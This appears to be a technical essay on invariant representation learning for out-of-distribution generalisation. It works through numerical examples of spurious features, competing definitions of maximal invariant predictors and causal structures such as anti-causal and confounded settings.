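If each label's share is the same in every domain, a fixed P(Φ given Y) also fixes the joint distribution and the other two quantities. The difference doesn't appear in the original example because half the labels are +1 in every domain. Li and colleagues overlook this condition when they argue that if a representation doesn't change between domains for cases of the same class, the label must be independent of the domain given the representation. Their own causal model lets the label shares vary, and the 0.75 and 0.43 above show that the inference then fails.

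*Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) uses different criteria for good and bad features, assuming that P(Y given the causal features) is fixed across domains and that P(the spurious features given Y) varies. Shape meets neither criterion when the label shares change, and meets both when only the frequency of shapes changes.

Matching P(Φ) has its own drawback when label shares differ, as Li and colleagues point out. A perfect feature, equal to the label, would be +1 in 50% of the first domain and 20% of the second, so it would fail the matching requirement. Any binary predictor that predicts +1 equally often in both domains must miss the true share in at least one of them, and its error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 30 percentage points.

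P(Y given Φ) is the relevant quantity when one classifier is used unchanged in a new domain. A fixed P(Φ given Y) is useful if we can find out the label shares in the new domain and correct the odds to match. Which of the two we can reasonably expect to stay fixed depends on the causal process behind the data.

Even if P(Y given Φ) is the same in every domain, a predictor based on Φ may not be equally accurate in all of them. Kamath and colleagues construct a feature with the values −1, 0 and +1, where the average label is always 0.3 times the value. A value of zero gives no information about the label, and domains differ in how often it occurs. The loss of the best predictor from this feature rises from 0.455 when zero never occurs to 0.5 when it always does, the same loss as ignoring the feature. Requiring the joint distribution of Φ and Y to be the same in every domain would prevent this,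 but they consider that too strict, because no representation could satisfy it when the proportions of the labels differ between domains.

### Stable in training, unstable elsewhere

A *pseudo-invariant feature* is stable across the training domains but not across all the domains of interest, which usually include some that nobody has sampled. In an example from Li and colleagues, an outline identifies a bear in any domain, while fur colour might be equally reliable in every training domain but misleading in a new one. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) call these "spurious invariant features" in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*. Wang and colleagues instead use that name for features whose own distribution is stable only across the training domains.

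To exclude such features, Liu and colleagues require the training domains to have the same invariance set as all the domains of interest. Methods that look for invariance across training domains rely on this condition, but the training data don't guarantee that it holds. Adding domains can shrink the invariance set but never enlarge it, so the set for the training domains may include features that are not invariant across all the domains of interest.

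Their example is a set of cat and dog photographs that differ in background and in the photographer's signature. In both training domains, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. A photographer named Irma signs 90% of the cat pictures in one domain and 10% in the other. Comparing the training domains therefore shows that the signature is spurious, but not that the background is. The domains of interest include one where every cat is in water and another where every cat is on grass, so the background is not a reliable predictor across them either.

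Liu and colleagues pass over a further difficulty in this example. The animal completely determines the label. Once we know that it is a cat, neither the domain nor the signature tells us anything more about the label, so a representation that keeps both the animal and the signature is in the invariance set. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*, call this pattern *fake invariance*: a feature is unstable alone but passes the invariance test when combined with the causal one. An ideal classifier would ignore the extra feature, but a trained network might not, because, as Nagarajan and colleagues showed, skews in the data can lead it to use a feature that it doesn't need.

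Nguyen and colleagues say that enough domains would eliminate these features, but that collecting labelled data from all possible domains is impractical. Varied training domains are not sufficient either, because, as *DivIL* (2025) points out, they can differ from one another and still be unlike the test domains. *DivIL* also warns of the opposite error, *over-invariance*, in which a strict penalty makes a model discard minor features that are stable. The exact invariance set of the training domains can't cause this error, because it contains everything that is invariant across the larger set of domains. The error must come from the penalty or from sampling noise.

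Some researchers try to close the gap with an extra assumption about invariant features. Nguyen and colleagues assume that knowing the label leaves less uncertainty about the invariant features than about the spurious ones. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training domains and reverses later. Given the label, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits for colour and 0.81 for shape, so the assumption favours colour, the wrong feature. Among the representations that predict well and pass the comparison, Li and colleagues prefer the one that retains the least information about the input. Shape and colour each take one bit to store, and colour predicts better, so this preference doesn't favour shape either. Both ideas may work when the stable feature is also the clearer one, but we can't tell from the training domains whether it is.

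### When stability carries over

Kamath and colleagues ask what else we would need to know about the domains. They consider a family of domains indexed by a number θ, such as the year or latitude, and assume the training domains cover part of the range of θ.

A learner can fail on new domains even when the domains change gradually. In one counterexample, the domains are indexed by θ, which runs from 0 to 1. As θ rises to 1/4, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour's agreement falls steadily from 100% to 70%. Colour then stays at 70% while shape's agreement falls towards zero, and neither rate ever jumps. A learner with data from all of the infinitely many domains below 1/4 would correctly conclude that shape is stable across them, but would still fail in later domains.

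The result changes if the probabilities are *analytic* functions of θ, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. An analytic function can't stay constant over a stretch and then start to change. Kamath and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two distinct domains from such a family have the same invariance set as the whole family. For each group of inputs, the average label is a ratio of two analytic functions. If this average varies across the family, two randomly chosen domains have zero probability of sharing the same value. Finitely many inputs can form only finitely many groups, so there is also zero probability that the two domains agree on any group whose average varies. For infinitely many possible inputs, their proof needs training domains that fill a whole stretch of the family, and they don't know whether fewer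 would be enough.

The two-feature example meets the conditions if only colour's agreement with the label varies. Any two different values, such as 90% and 80%, then identify the invariance set. If shape's agreement could vary too, a pair of domains where it is exactly 75% in both would be one of the rare coincidences that the theorem excludes. We could dismiss that coincidence and trust shape if the domains were drawn at random. But researchers seldom draw their domains at random, and two hospitals in the same city may have the same value because they share a supplier.

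Finite samples weaken the result further, because the proof depends on exact equality. Suppose a feature's agreement with the label follows the analytic curve

0.9 − 0.8 / (1 + e^(−20(θ − 0.7))).

Between θ = 0 and θ = 1/4 the agreement falls by about 0.01 percentage points, and by θ = 1 it is near 10%. We would need about 75 million cases from each end of the training range to detect the early change as a difference of two standard errors. The theorem applies to this curve but would not help anyone with a dataset of ordinary size.

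### Who chooses the domains?

No correlation holds in every possible domain, so we cannot avoid choosing a set of domains by including them all. Kamath and colleagues note that adding even one irrelevant domain can break the invariances found in training.

The answer still depends on which domains are included when a probability distribution over domains replaces the set. Wang and colleagues object that the space of all possible domains has no strict mathematical definition, which makes it hard to put a distribution on it, and they consider any target domain from a specified set instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats the set of all domains as an abstract space. In its example of cell images, each hospital is a domain, and someone still has to decide which hospitals the space contains.

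In practice, whoever divides up the data chooses the domains. Liu and colleagues split a personal income dataset into ten domains by sex and race, and a house price dataset into six by year of construction. Other divisions could give different answers. For example, the relation between floor area and price might be stable from decade to decade but vary between neighbourhoods.

Some ways of dividing the data into domains would be meaningless. If we put the cases where shape predicts the label correctly in one domain and the cases where it doesn't in another, shape's agreement with the label falls from 100% in the first to 0% in the second. We could do the same to any imperfect feature. Such a split is evidence against shape only if the model might have to work in domains like these.

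This dependence invites the objection that the definition is arbitrary, since we can make colour spurious or acceptable by editing a list. But once the list is fixed, nobody can choose the answer, which follows from the distributions. The list is also open to criticism, because it amounts to a claim about where the model will work. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes the connection explicit for squared error. If the spurious feature carries no further information about the target in deployment once we know the core features, then

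deployment error = error after averaging out the spurious feature + variation that the spurious feature causes.

The last term can't be negative, so relying on the feature can only add to the error.

Suppose we will use the ERM predictor from the two-feature example in a domain where colour agrees with the label half the time. On the same scale as before, its loss there is 0.576, of which 0.397 remains after averaging out colour and 0.179 comes from the variation that colour causes. If we will instead use it only in the first training domain, the condition fails because colour is informative there. The ERM predictor's loss is then 0.167, compared with 0.375 for the best predictor from shape alone, so removing colour would be a mistake. Two people who disagree about whether to remove colour may expect to use the model in different domains, and they can look for evidence about where it will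 be used. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* adds that features which change between settings often carry some information that remains valid, and the argument applies only to the information that does not remain valid.

The objection still partly holds when nobody knows where a model will be used, as when anyone can download it. Choosing the domains then partly means deciding which failures to guard against, and the data don't determine that decision. A vendor could also leave out the hospitals where its model fails, so that every feature the model uses would pass the test. Publishing the list of hospitals doesn't prevent this, but it lets buyers check whether any are like their own.

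## When is there exactly one maximal invariant representation?

The distributions of a fixed list of domains determine which representations are invariant. Usually there are several, and a learner has to choose one. The two-feature example has three: shape, the product X1·X2, and the representation that puts every input in one group. The natural choice is the invariant representation that discards the least information, which researchers call "maximal". But they use the word in three senses, which can pick out different representations.

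### Three meanings of "maximal"

If a representation Φ′ is finer than Φ, then Φ is a function of Φ′, Φ = g(Φ′), because a case's group under Φ′ determines its group under Φ. An invariant representation is *maximal* in the weakest sense if no finer representation is invariant. It is the *greatest* invariant representation if every other invariant representation is a function of it.

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Maximal Invariant Predictor*, rank representations by how well they predict the label instead. Their *maximal invariant predictor* is the member of the invariance set with the largest mutual information with the label,

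H(Y) − H(Y given Φ),

which is the average number of bits of uncertainty about Y that Φ removes. Liu and colleagues adopt the same definition.

The three meanings differ in the two-feature example. Shape is maximal, because splitting either of its groups by colour would make the result unstable. The product X1·X2 is also maximal, although it is useless for prediction. There is no greatest invariant representation, because it would have to be at least as fine as both shape and the product. Together these reveal the colour, so it would have to keep the whole input, which is not invariant. Shape is still the only maximal invariant predictor.

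| An invariant representation such that... | Does one always exist? | Is it unique? | Two-feature example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no finer one is invariant | Yes, for finitely many inputs | Not always | Shape; the product |
| every other one is a function of it | No | Yes, up to relabelling | None |
| none is more informative about the label | Yes, for finitely many inputs | Not always | Shape |

The second column requires at least one representation to be invariant, an assumption Koyama and Yamaguchi also make. This assumption fails in the earlier example where positives fall from 50% to 20%, if shape is the only input. Shape is not invariant there, and neither is the only other grouping, which puts every case together, because the share of positives still changes.

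No invariant representation contains more information about the label than a greatest one, M, because all the others are functions of M. But others may be equally informative. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four input variables. The label is 2·X1 + X2 plus noise, X3 is an effect of the label whose strength differs between two domains, and X4 is unrelated to everything else. A set of variables is invariant here if the best linear predictor from those variables has the same coefficients in every domain. The invariant sets are the eight that leave out X3. The set {X1, X2, X4} contains all the others, but {X1, X2} predicts just as well because X4 gets a coefficient of zero.

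Koyama and Yamaguchi state that the maximal invariant predictor is unique when a single invariant set of variables generates all the invariant features. X4 shows that the predictions are unique, but the representation need not be. If M is the greatest invariant representation and Φ is equally informative, then M adds no predictive information to Φ, so the best predictions from the two are the same. Φ may still assign the same value to inputs that M distinguishes.

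### When someone declares which inputs are equivalent

Uniqueness is easy to prove if invariance means giving the same output for inputs that someone has declared equivalent. In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) study networks that learn from unlabelled images and their edited copies. An edit such as cropping or recolouring is supposed to leave the label unchanged, so the original and the copy count as equivalent. These equivalences divide the inputs into classes, and a function is invariant if it is constant on each class.

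Suppose two representations, Φ1 and Φ2, are invariant in this sense. If x and x′ are equivalent, then Φ1 has the same value for both, and so does Φ2. The pair (Φ1, Φ2) therefore does too, so combining invariant representations always gives another invariant representation, and combining all of them gives the greatest one.

Dubois and colleagues describe the result directly. Let M(x) be the number of the class that x belongs to, so that

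x is equivalent to x′ if and only if M(x) = M(x′).

They call M a maximal invariant. Every invariant function g has the form g(x) = c(M(x)), where c(m) is the value of g on any input in class m. The choice of input doesn't matter because g is constant on the class. If M′ is another maximal invariant, then M and M′ are functions of each other. These functions are inverses, so M and M′ differ only in how they label the classes.

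Bellaard, Smets and Duits (2025), in *Universal Collection of Euclidean Invariants between Pairs of Position-Orientations*, call an invariant with this property *universal* and give a practical test for it. They show that an invariant is universal if, from any of its values, we can construct an input that is equivalent to every input with that value. Any other invariant j is then a function of the first one, because j has the same value on the constructed input as on every input equivalent to it.

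Bellaard and colleagues apply their work to networks that predict the properties of molecules, where the predictions should not change when a molecule is moved, rotated or reflected. An earlier network described pairs of points, each with a direction attached, by three invariant numbers. They found two pairs that have the same three numbers but are not equivalent, so the description had discarded information it could have kept while remaining invariant. Replacing it with four numbers that form a universal collection reduced the error on 10 of 12 chemical properties, and by an average of 14.4% across all 12.

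In the two-feature example, we could declare that inputs differing only in colour are equivalent. Only two of the fifteen groupings then pass: the grouping by shape, which is the greatest, and the one that puts every input in a single group. The product, which the comparison across domains could not exclude, now fails because changing a digit's colour changes it.

Dubois and colleagues also calculate how much such a declaration helps a learner. If there are K classes and the label is constant on each, the expected error of an ideal representation after n labelled examples is at worst (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. After ten examples, this is about 5.6% for four classes and 0.1% for two. But someone has to know in advance which differences don't matter, and the learner can't use the data to correct a wrong declaration.

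### Two stable features that cannot be combined

The proof of uniqueness fails when invariance means that P(Y given Φ) is the same in every domain. This condition applies to the average label within each group of inputs that share a value of Φ. Combining two representations splits their groups into smaller ones, whose average labels can change in opposite directions between domains while the average over the larger group stays the same.

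A simple constructed example shows this. In each of two domains, A and B, half the labels are +1, and shape and colour each agree with the label 80% of the time. Their errors are independent in domain A but occur in exactly the same cases in domain B, so shape and colour always match there.

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y = +1 given shape +1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(Y = +1 given colour +1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
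| P(Y = +1 given both +1) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| P(Y = +1 given shape +1, colour −1) | 0.50 | Never occurs |
| Cases where shape and colour match | 68% | 100% |

Shape and colour are each invariant alone, but the pair is not. When both are +1 in domain A, they are two independent pieces of evidence, so the odds of a +1 label are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. In domain B, colour only repeats shape, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

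Of the fifteen groupings, seven pass and three of those are maximal. One separates the two kinds of mismatch from each other and from the matches, and carries no information about the label. The other two, shape and colour, predict the label equally well, each removing 0.28 bits of uncertainty about it. Exchanging the names "shape" and "colour" leaves every probability in both domains the same, so these distributions alone give no basis for choosing between them. More data from A and B wouldn't help. A third domain could distinguish them, for instance if colour agreed with the label only 60% of the time there while shape stayed at 80%.

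The example also shows that requiring exact invariance can rule out a predictor that does at least as well in both domains and better in one. The best predictor from shape alone outputs +0.6 or −0.6, and its loss is 0.32 in both domains, on the scale used before. The average of that predictor and the corresponding one for colour outputs ±0.6 when the features match and 0 when they don't. Its loss is 0.32 in domain B and 0.26 in domain A. It fails the invariance test because an output of 0.6 goes with an average label of 0.88 in A and 0.60 in B.

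Gu and colleagues describe a similar failure with continuous variables. X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect of it:

Y = X1 + noise, X2 = s·Y + noise.

The strength s is 1/2 in one domain and 2 in the other. With the chosen noise levels, the best linear predictor of Y from X2 has slope s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 for both values of s. The slope on X1 is 1 in both domains. Each variable therefore passes the invariance test on its own, but the pair fails because its coefficients differ between the domains.

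Their definition of a *maximum invariant set* requires the coefficients of any set of variables that would improve the pooled prediction to change between domains. X1 would improve on the prediction from X2, and X2 on the prediction from X1, but neither variable's coefficient changes, so no maximum invariant set exists.

This example depends on comparing only slopes. The spread of Y around the line differs between the domains, with X2 leaving 80% of the variance of Y unexplained in the first and 20% in the second, so comparing the whole of P(Y given X2) would reject X2 and leave X1. In the example with domains A and B, the whole conditional distribution of the label given each feature is the same in both domains, so a stricter comparison doesn't help.

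Gu and colleagues' example also reveals a problem with ranking invariant representations by how well they predict, because the ranking can depend on how many cases come from each domain. X1 explains half the variance of Y in each domain. X2 explains 20% in one and 80% in the other, which also averages to half if the domains contribute equally. If 60% of the cases came from the second domain, X2 would explain 56%, more than X1. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) treats the domain as an index that the experimenter chooses, and objects to inventing a probability distribution over domains when none exists. Choosing the most informative invariant representation for the pooled data requires such a distribution, although testing for invariance doesn't.

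### How likely is a tie?

Gu and colleagues regard such cases as rare in causal problems. They cite an earlier theorem that a maximum invariant set always exists if the domains differ through *non-degenerate* interventions on the inputs, and interventions are non-degenerate with probability 1 under a suitable measure. In their example, two different values of s give the same slope only if their product is 1, as with 1/2 and 2. If the values were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of this would be zero.

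A near-tie is almost as troublesome in practice. If the second strength were 1.9, the slopes would be 0.400 and 0.412. This gap would reach two standard errors only with almost 19,000 cases from each domain, and with less data X2 would probably pass.

Ties can also arise from a deliberate decision rather than a numerical coincidence. Suppose two blood tests each give the right answer 80% of the time, and most errors come from contaminated samples. One hospital runs the tests on separate samples, so their errors are independent. Another runs both on the same sample, so they fail together. Each test is equally accurate at both hospitals, but two positive results are much stronger evidence at the first. This is close to the example with domains A and B. A theorem about randomly chosen interventions gives little reason to rule out ties when domains differ because of a decision like this.

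*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves when the invariant part of the input can be identified in a linear model. The model assumes that this part is a subspace of fixed dimension. The *invariance gap* of a candidate subspace measures how much the distribution of the label given that subspace differs between domains. The invariant subspace is identifiable exactly when no other subspace of the same dimension has a gap of zero. This condition is necessary because the data can't distinguish two subspaces that both have zero gap. It is sufficient because, when only the invariant subspace has zero gap, all subspaces beyond any given distance from it have gaps above some positive minimum. A learner that estimates the gaps accurately enough will therefore end up close to the invariant subspace. The theorem doesn't determine whether another subspace has zero gap in a particular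 dataset.

Conditional independence is one assumption that rules out the tie between shape and colour. It requires the two features to be independent given the label in every domain, which they aren't in domain B. When it holds, the odds from each feature multiply. If the label shares are also the same in every domain and each feature is invariant alone, the combined odds can't change between domains, so the pair is invariant too.

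### Features that are stable only together

Testing features one at a time can also go wrong in the opposite direction and reject features that are reliable when used together, as with smoking and asbestos. A linear example, again constructed for the purpose, makes the size of the effect clear. Suppose that

Y = X1 + X2 + noise, X1 = c·X2 + noise,

where all the noise terms are independent and c differs between domains. If we know both X1 and X2, the best prediction is their sum in every domain, so the pair is invariant. But if we use X2 alone, it also has to stand in for the part of X1 that goes with it. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

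Y = (1 + c)·X2 + noise,

so the slope on X2 is 1 + c. If c is 1 in one domain and −2 in another, the slope is 2 in the first and −1 in the second. A cause of Y, whose own effect is the same everywhere, thus appears to reverse direction. X1 fails as well. When X2 and the noise in X1 both have a variance of 1, the slope on X1 alone is 1.5 in the first domain and 0.6 in the second. Someone who tested the variables separately would discard both and have nothing left to predict with.

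Koyama and Yamaguchi built a version of Coloured MNIST with this property. As before, the red and green colours are an unreliable guide to the label. They added a blue channel that is either on or off. The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time when the blue channel is off and 25% of the time when it is on. Domains differ in how often the blue channel is on, so the digit's overall agreement with the label varies. The blue channel by itself carries no information about the label. Someone who knows both the digit and the blue channel can be right 75% of the time in every domain by reversing the answer whenever blue is on.

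In Koyama and Yamaguchi's tests, the best possible predictor from the digit alone had a worst-case accuracy of 25%. ERM reached 17.6%, invariant risk minimisation 43.0%, and their own method, designed to find the maximal invariant predictor, 59.4%. They conclude that their method was using the blue channel, since no predictor from the digit alone could do so well. Their method still fell well short of the 75% that was possible.

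*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) turns this dependence between features into a condition for identifying the right set of variables. Leaving out a variable that belongs in the set must break invariance. Adding a spurious variable must break it too, and a spurious variable must never compensate exactly for one that was left out. The pair X1 and X2 above meets the first requirement because neither variable is invariant without the other. The four-variable example of Gu and colleagues fails it because X1 and X2 are independent there, so X1 alone has the same slope in both domains. The largest invariant set still gives the right predictions in that example, so the first requirement is stricter than prediction needs.

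Testing a feature alone therefore doesn't tell us whether it belongs in an invariant representation, because features that pass individually may fail together, and vice versa. We have to test sets of features, or groupings of inputs, and their number grows very fast. Four inputs can be grouped in 15 ways and ten inputs in 115,975, which may partly explain why finding invariant representations can be computationally hard.

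### What it means to ignore a feature

A representation *retains* a feature if the feature is a function of it, meaning that the group a case is in determines the feature's value. A feature is spurious relative to a set of domains if it helps to predict the label in at least one of them but no representation that retains it is invariant across the set.

When a greatest invariant representation M exists, some invariant representation retains a given feature exactly when that feature is a function of M. Without a greatest one, the definition still applies, but some maximal invariant representations may retain features that others don't.

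In the two-feature example, colour is spurious because none of the four groupings that retain it, from colour alone to the full pair, is invariant. Shape is not spurious. In the linear example, X1 and X2 are not spurious either, because the pair retains both and is invariant. The same is true of smoking if the hospitals record asbestos. In the example with domains A and B, neither shape nor colour is spurious, since each is invariant alone. But an invariant model cannot use both, and the domains provide no basis for choosing between them.

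This definition allows features that do no harm in an ideal predictor. For example, the photographer's signature in the cat and dog photographs is not spurious, because it passes the comparison together with the animal, even though no predictor needs it. We could exclude the signature by choosing the coarsest of the most informative invariant representations, which would also drop X4 from the four-variable example.

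*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) finds the same pattern in causal graphs. Under its assumptions, the direct causes of Y form an invariant set, but so does any larger set that adds variables Y does not affect. The direct causes are guaranteed to be the smallest invariant set only under further assumptions. Even then, the smallest set may not predict Y best. Koyama and Yamaguchi mention a chain in which the domain influences X, X causes Y, and Y causes Z in the same way in every domain. X and Z together are invariant and predict Y better than X alone.

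To guarantee a maximal invariant predictor, Liu and colleagues make an assumption that concerns such redundant features. They assume a representation Φ* that is invariant and also sufficient, in the sense that the label equals a function of Φ* plus noise that is independent of the input. If this holds in every domain, nothing else in the input helps to predict the label once we know Φ*, and the whole input also passes the invariance test. The assumption fits the signature but not colour in the two-feature example, because colour improves predictions in both training domains even when we know the shape.

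A model's representation can retain information that its predictions don't depend on. For example, a network may encode colour in its representation while its last layer gives colour no weight. According to *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026), accurate prediction can show that a representation contains enough information, but not that it has excluded the information the predictor doesn't use.

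### Does the best invariant predictor have the lowest worst-case loss?

Choosing the most informative invariant representation doesn't always minimise the worst-case loss. In the two-feature example, the best predictor for the 80% domain uses both features, and its loss is at most 0.264 in either training domain. The best predictor from shape alone has a loss of 0.375 in both, so it is the worse choice if the model will only be used in those two domains.

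Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that the maximal invariant predictor minimises the worst-case loss under two conditions. One invariant set of variables must generate all the invariant features, and at least one invariant representation Φ must satisfy *controllability*. Roughly, this means that by changing only aspects of the domain that don't affect Φ, we can reach a domain where the rest of the input doesn't help prediction once we know Φ. In their example, Φ is the appearance of an animal, and a photographer can make the background useless for prediction by putting every animal in front of the same green screen.

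For shape, a domain where colour agrees with the label half the time would serve the same purpose as the green screen. The two-feature example has no such domain, but doesn't need one once we include the test domain. For a fixed predictor, the loss changes linearly with colour's rate of agreement, so its loss at 50% can't exceed the larger of its losses at 90% and 10%. No predictor has a loss below 0.375 at 50%, so none can have a lower worst-case loss than shape. Shape is therefore the best choice if colour's relationship with the label might reverse, but a poor one if their rate of agreement will always stay between 80% and 90%.

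### Naming what the model ignores

An invariant representation Φ determines which inputs a model treats alike, but there is more than one way to describe what the model drops. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, a and b, and Φ keeps a. We can say that Φ drops b or that it drops a + b, because either one, together with a, determines the input. Both are called *complements* of a.

In the two-feature example, shape has two binary complements, colour and the product X1·X2. The product is a complement because it indicates whether the colour matches the shape, so the shape and the product together determine the colour. Colour's relation to the label varies between domains, but the product carries no information about the label in any domain. Whether a shape-only model drops something unstable therefore depends on which complement we choose.

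This affects theories that make assumptions about the complement. Liu and colleagues write the input as a function of the invariant part and a second variable, and assume that this variable's relation to the label can change arbitrarily between domains. In the two-feature example, colour could satisfy this assumption but the product could not.

We need an extra convention to single out one complement, such as orthogonality for linear features. If a and b are perpendicular axes, this convention picks b rather than a + b as the complement of a. But the result depends on how we draw the axes. If we had recorded each input as a and a + b and drawn those as perpendicular, the same convention would pick a + b.

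Wang and colleagues get a unique decomposition by fixing the axes in advance. They treat each coordinate of a network's internal representation as a feature and sort the coordinates into three groups: those whose distribution is stable in all domains, those whose distribution is stable only in the training domains, and those whose distribution varies within the training domains. Each coordinate belongs to exactly one group, so every representation splits uniquely into three parts. Rotating the axes could give a different split. Like other tests that examine features one at a time, this sorting can also miss changes in how features are related. Shape and colour each have the same distribution in domains A and B above, so both would count as stable, even though the share of cases where they match rises from 68% to 100%.

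Another possible convention is to choose a complement that is statistically independent of Φ, as Koyama and Yamaguchi do. In each training domain of the two-feature example, this selects the product, because shape and colour match equally often whether the shape is +1 or −1. Colour isn't independent of shape, since it tends to match it. However, independence doesn't always determine a single complement. If shape and colour were independent fair coin flips, colour and the product would both be independent of shape.

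Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, instead look for two parts that are independent of each other given the label. Each part must also be correlated with the label, and together they must recover all the underlying features. In the two-feature example, these conditions pick colour and exclude the product, which matches our original description of the data.

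Salaudeen and Koyejo claim that, under their assumptions about how the data arose, this condition is enough to identify the part that works in every domain. But if shape and colour satisfy the condition, they still satisfy it when we swap their roles, so we need more information to choose which to keep. Comparing domains can provide it when only one of the two is stable. In domains A and B both are stable, and the condition fails in B because shape and colour always match there, so they can't be independent within a class.

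## Which causal assumptions settle what should be ignored?

In domains A and B, shape and colour were each stable, but no invariant representation could keep both, and the distributions gave no basis for choosing between them. Someone who knows that the colour comes from the ink, and that changing the ink doesn't change the digit, would choose shape. This knowledge is causal because it concerns what would happen to an image if someone changed how it was made.

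### What would the input have been?

Veitch and colleagues express such knowledge with *potential outcomes*. Let Z be a factor that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as the lighting when a nurse photographs a patient's eye. X(z) is the input we would have seen if someone had set Z to z and left everything else alone. For one patient, X(bright) and X(dim) are two photographs of the same eye at the same moment, and at most one of them exists. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

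f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except perhaps in cases that have zero probability.

The earlier argument about declared equivalences also applies here, except that the causal process determines which inputs are equivalent. There is therefore a most informative counterfactually invariant function, called the *invariant part* of X. A function of the input is counterfactually invariant exactly when it can be computed from the invariant part. With finitely many inputs, we can construct the invariant part by linking two inputs whenever some case would have produced one under z and the other under z′, then mapping each input to the group it belongs to through chains of links. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant part also exists in more general settings, such as when Z is discrete.

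Counterfactual invariance applies to each case separately, so opposite changes can't cancel out as they could in average labels. If Z changes only the colour in domains A and B, the links join inputs that differ only in colour, so the invariant part is shape. If Z changes only the shape, the invariant part is colour. The assumption about what Z changes therefore determines whether to ignore colour or shape, and a wrong assumption would lead to ignoring the wrong feature.

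### A spurious factor and a common cause

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, ask what kind of difference between domains makes counterfactual invariance a sensible aim. Their main example is a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the eye. The model's performance differed significantly between the 11 clinics in Thailand that used it, particularly in how it rejected uncertain cases. Possible reasons included the lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of the eye drops that widen the pupil.

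In Wang and Veitch's framework, a *spurious factor of variation* Z has three properties. It is a cause of the input X, as lighting is of a photograph. It is not a cause of the label Y, just as lighting doesn't damage blood vessels. And it is statistically associated with Y, as it would be if staff left the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight. Without this association, ordinary training would not lead a model to use Z. The definition applies even if nobody has recorded Z or knows what it is.

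The association comes from an unobserved common cause U of Z and Y, and domains differ only in the distribution of U:

Pᵉ(X, Y) = Σ Pᵉ(U = u) × P(X, Y given U = u), summed over the values u.

The second factor has no superscript because it is the same in every domain. The framework also requires that no other variable causes U and that U doesn't confound the relation between the invariant part and the label.

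The two-feature example fits this description. Suppose the images come from four suppliers, each of which sends images with only one label and one colour, and let U be the supplier. The two suppliers whose colour matches the label send 90% of the images in the first training domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the test domain. Each supplier's images and the relation between label and shape stay the same across domains.

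### Three causal structures

Wang and Veitch prove that domains fit this framework only if their shared causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects) belongs to one of three families. In each family, a different one of the three statistical criteria holds for the invariant part, and hence for every counterfactually invariant representation Φ.

In an *anti-causal* problem, the label is a cause of the input. Retinopathy damages blood vessels, and the damage shows in the photograph. The disease produces the same damage at every clinic, so P(Φ given Y) is the same everywhere. A predictor's average loss can then change only if the mix of labels does:

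loss in domain e = Σ Pᵉ(Y = y) × average loss on cases with label y.

For a predictor that uses only Φ, the second factor is the same in every domain. The earlier fever example shows how much the first factor can matter. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so a rule that diagnoses the disease in everyone with a fever is wrong for 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. If half the patients have the disease, the rule's error is 15%. If 10% have it, the error falls to 11%, but diagnosing nobody would be wrong only 10% of the time. Wang and Veitch think that label shares seldom shift much in practice. If so, a predictor based on Φ will stay close to the best one.

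Correcting for a larger shift requires the label shares in the new domain. When unlabelled inputs from that domain are available, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, estimate these shares using features with a stable P(Φ given Y). Suppose that at every hospital, 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it have a fever, and that 17% of all patients at a new hospital have a fever. If p is the share with the disease there, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.17, so p is 0.1.

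In a *confounded-descendant* problem, the invariant part is the direct causes of the label. Wang and Veitch's example is predicting a disease from many medical tests, some of which reflect its causes and others its effects. Patients' demographics may affect any of the results, in ways that vary between hospitals. The common cause U can change how often the causes of the disease occur, but it affects the disease only through them. If Φ retains those causes, P(Y given Φ) is therefore the same at every hospital, and so is the best predictor based on them. Invariant risk minimisation assumes this setting.

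In a *confounded-outcome* problem, the invariant part and U can each affect the label separately. Suppose we want to predict from a review's text whether at least one reader will call it helpful. Upbeat people may be more common among writers and readers of book reviews than of electronics reviews, and they may also be more likely to call a review helpful. The strength of the association between the text's cheerfulness and the label then depends on the product. Since U doesn't affect the invariant part of the text, P(Φ) is the same for every product.

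This stability is of little use for prediction, because the relation between Φ and the label can still change. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed. Enthusiasts call 90% of detailed reviews and 10% of brief ones helpful, while casual buyers call 30% and 70% helpful. If 80% of readers are enthusiasts, a detailed review has a 78% chance of being called helpful. If only 20% are, the chance falls to 42%, and brief reviews are more likely to be called helpful. Veitch and colleagues show that the best predictor remains the best if the label shares stay the same and the effects of Φ and U add up, so that detail helps a review equally with every kind of reader. They also assume that the spurious factor doesn't further help predict the label once we account for its own association with the label.

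| Causal structure | Example | What stays the same | Does the best predictor from the invariant part stay the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Disease from a retinal photograph | P(Φ given Y) | Yes, if the label shares stay the same |
| Confounded descendant | Disease from tests that reflect its causes | P(Y given Φ) | Yes |
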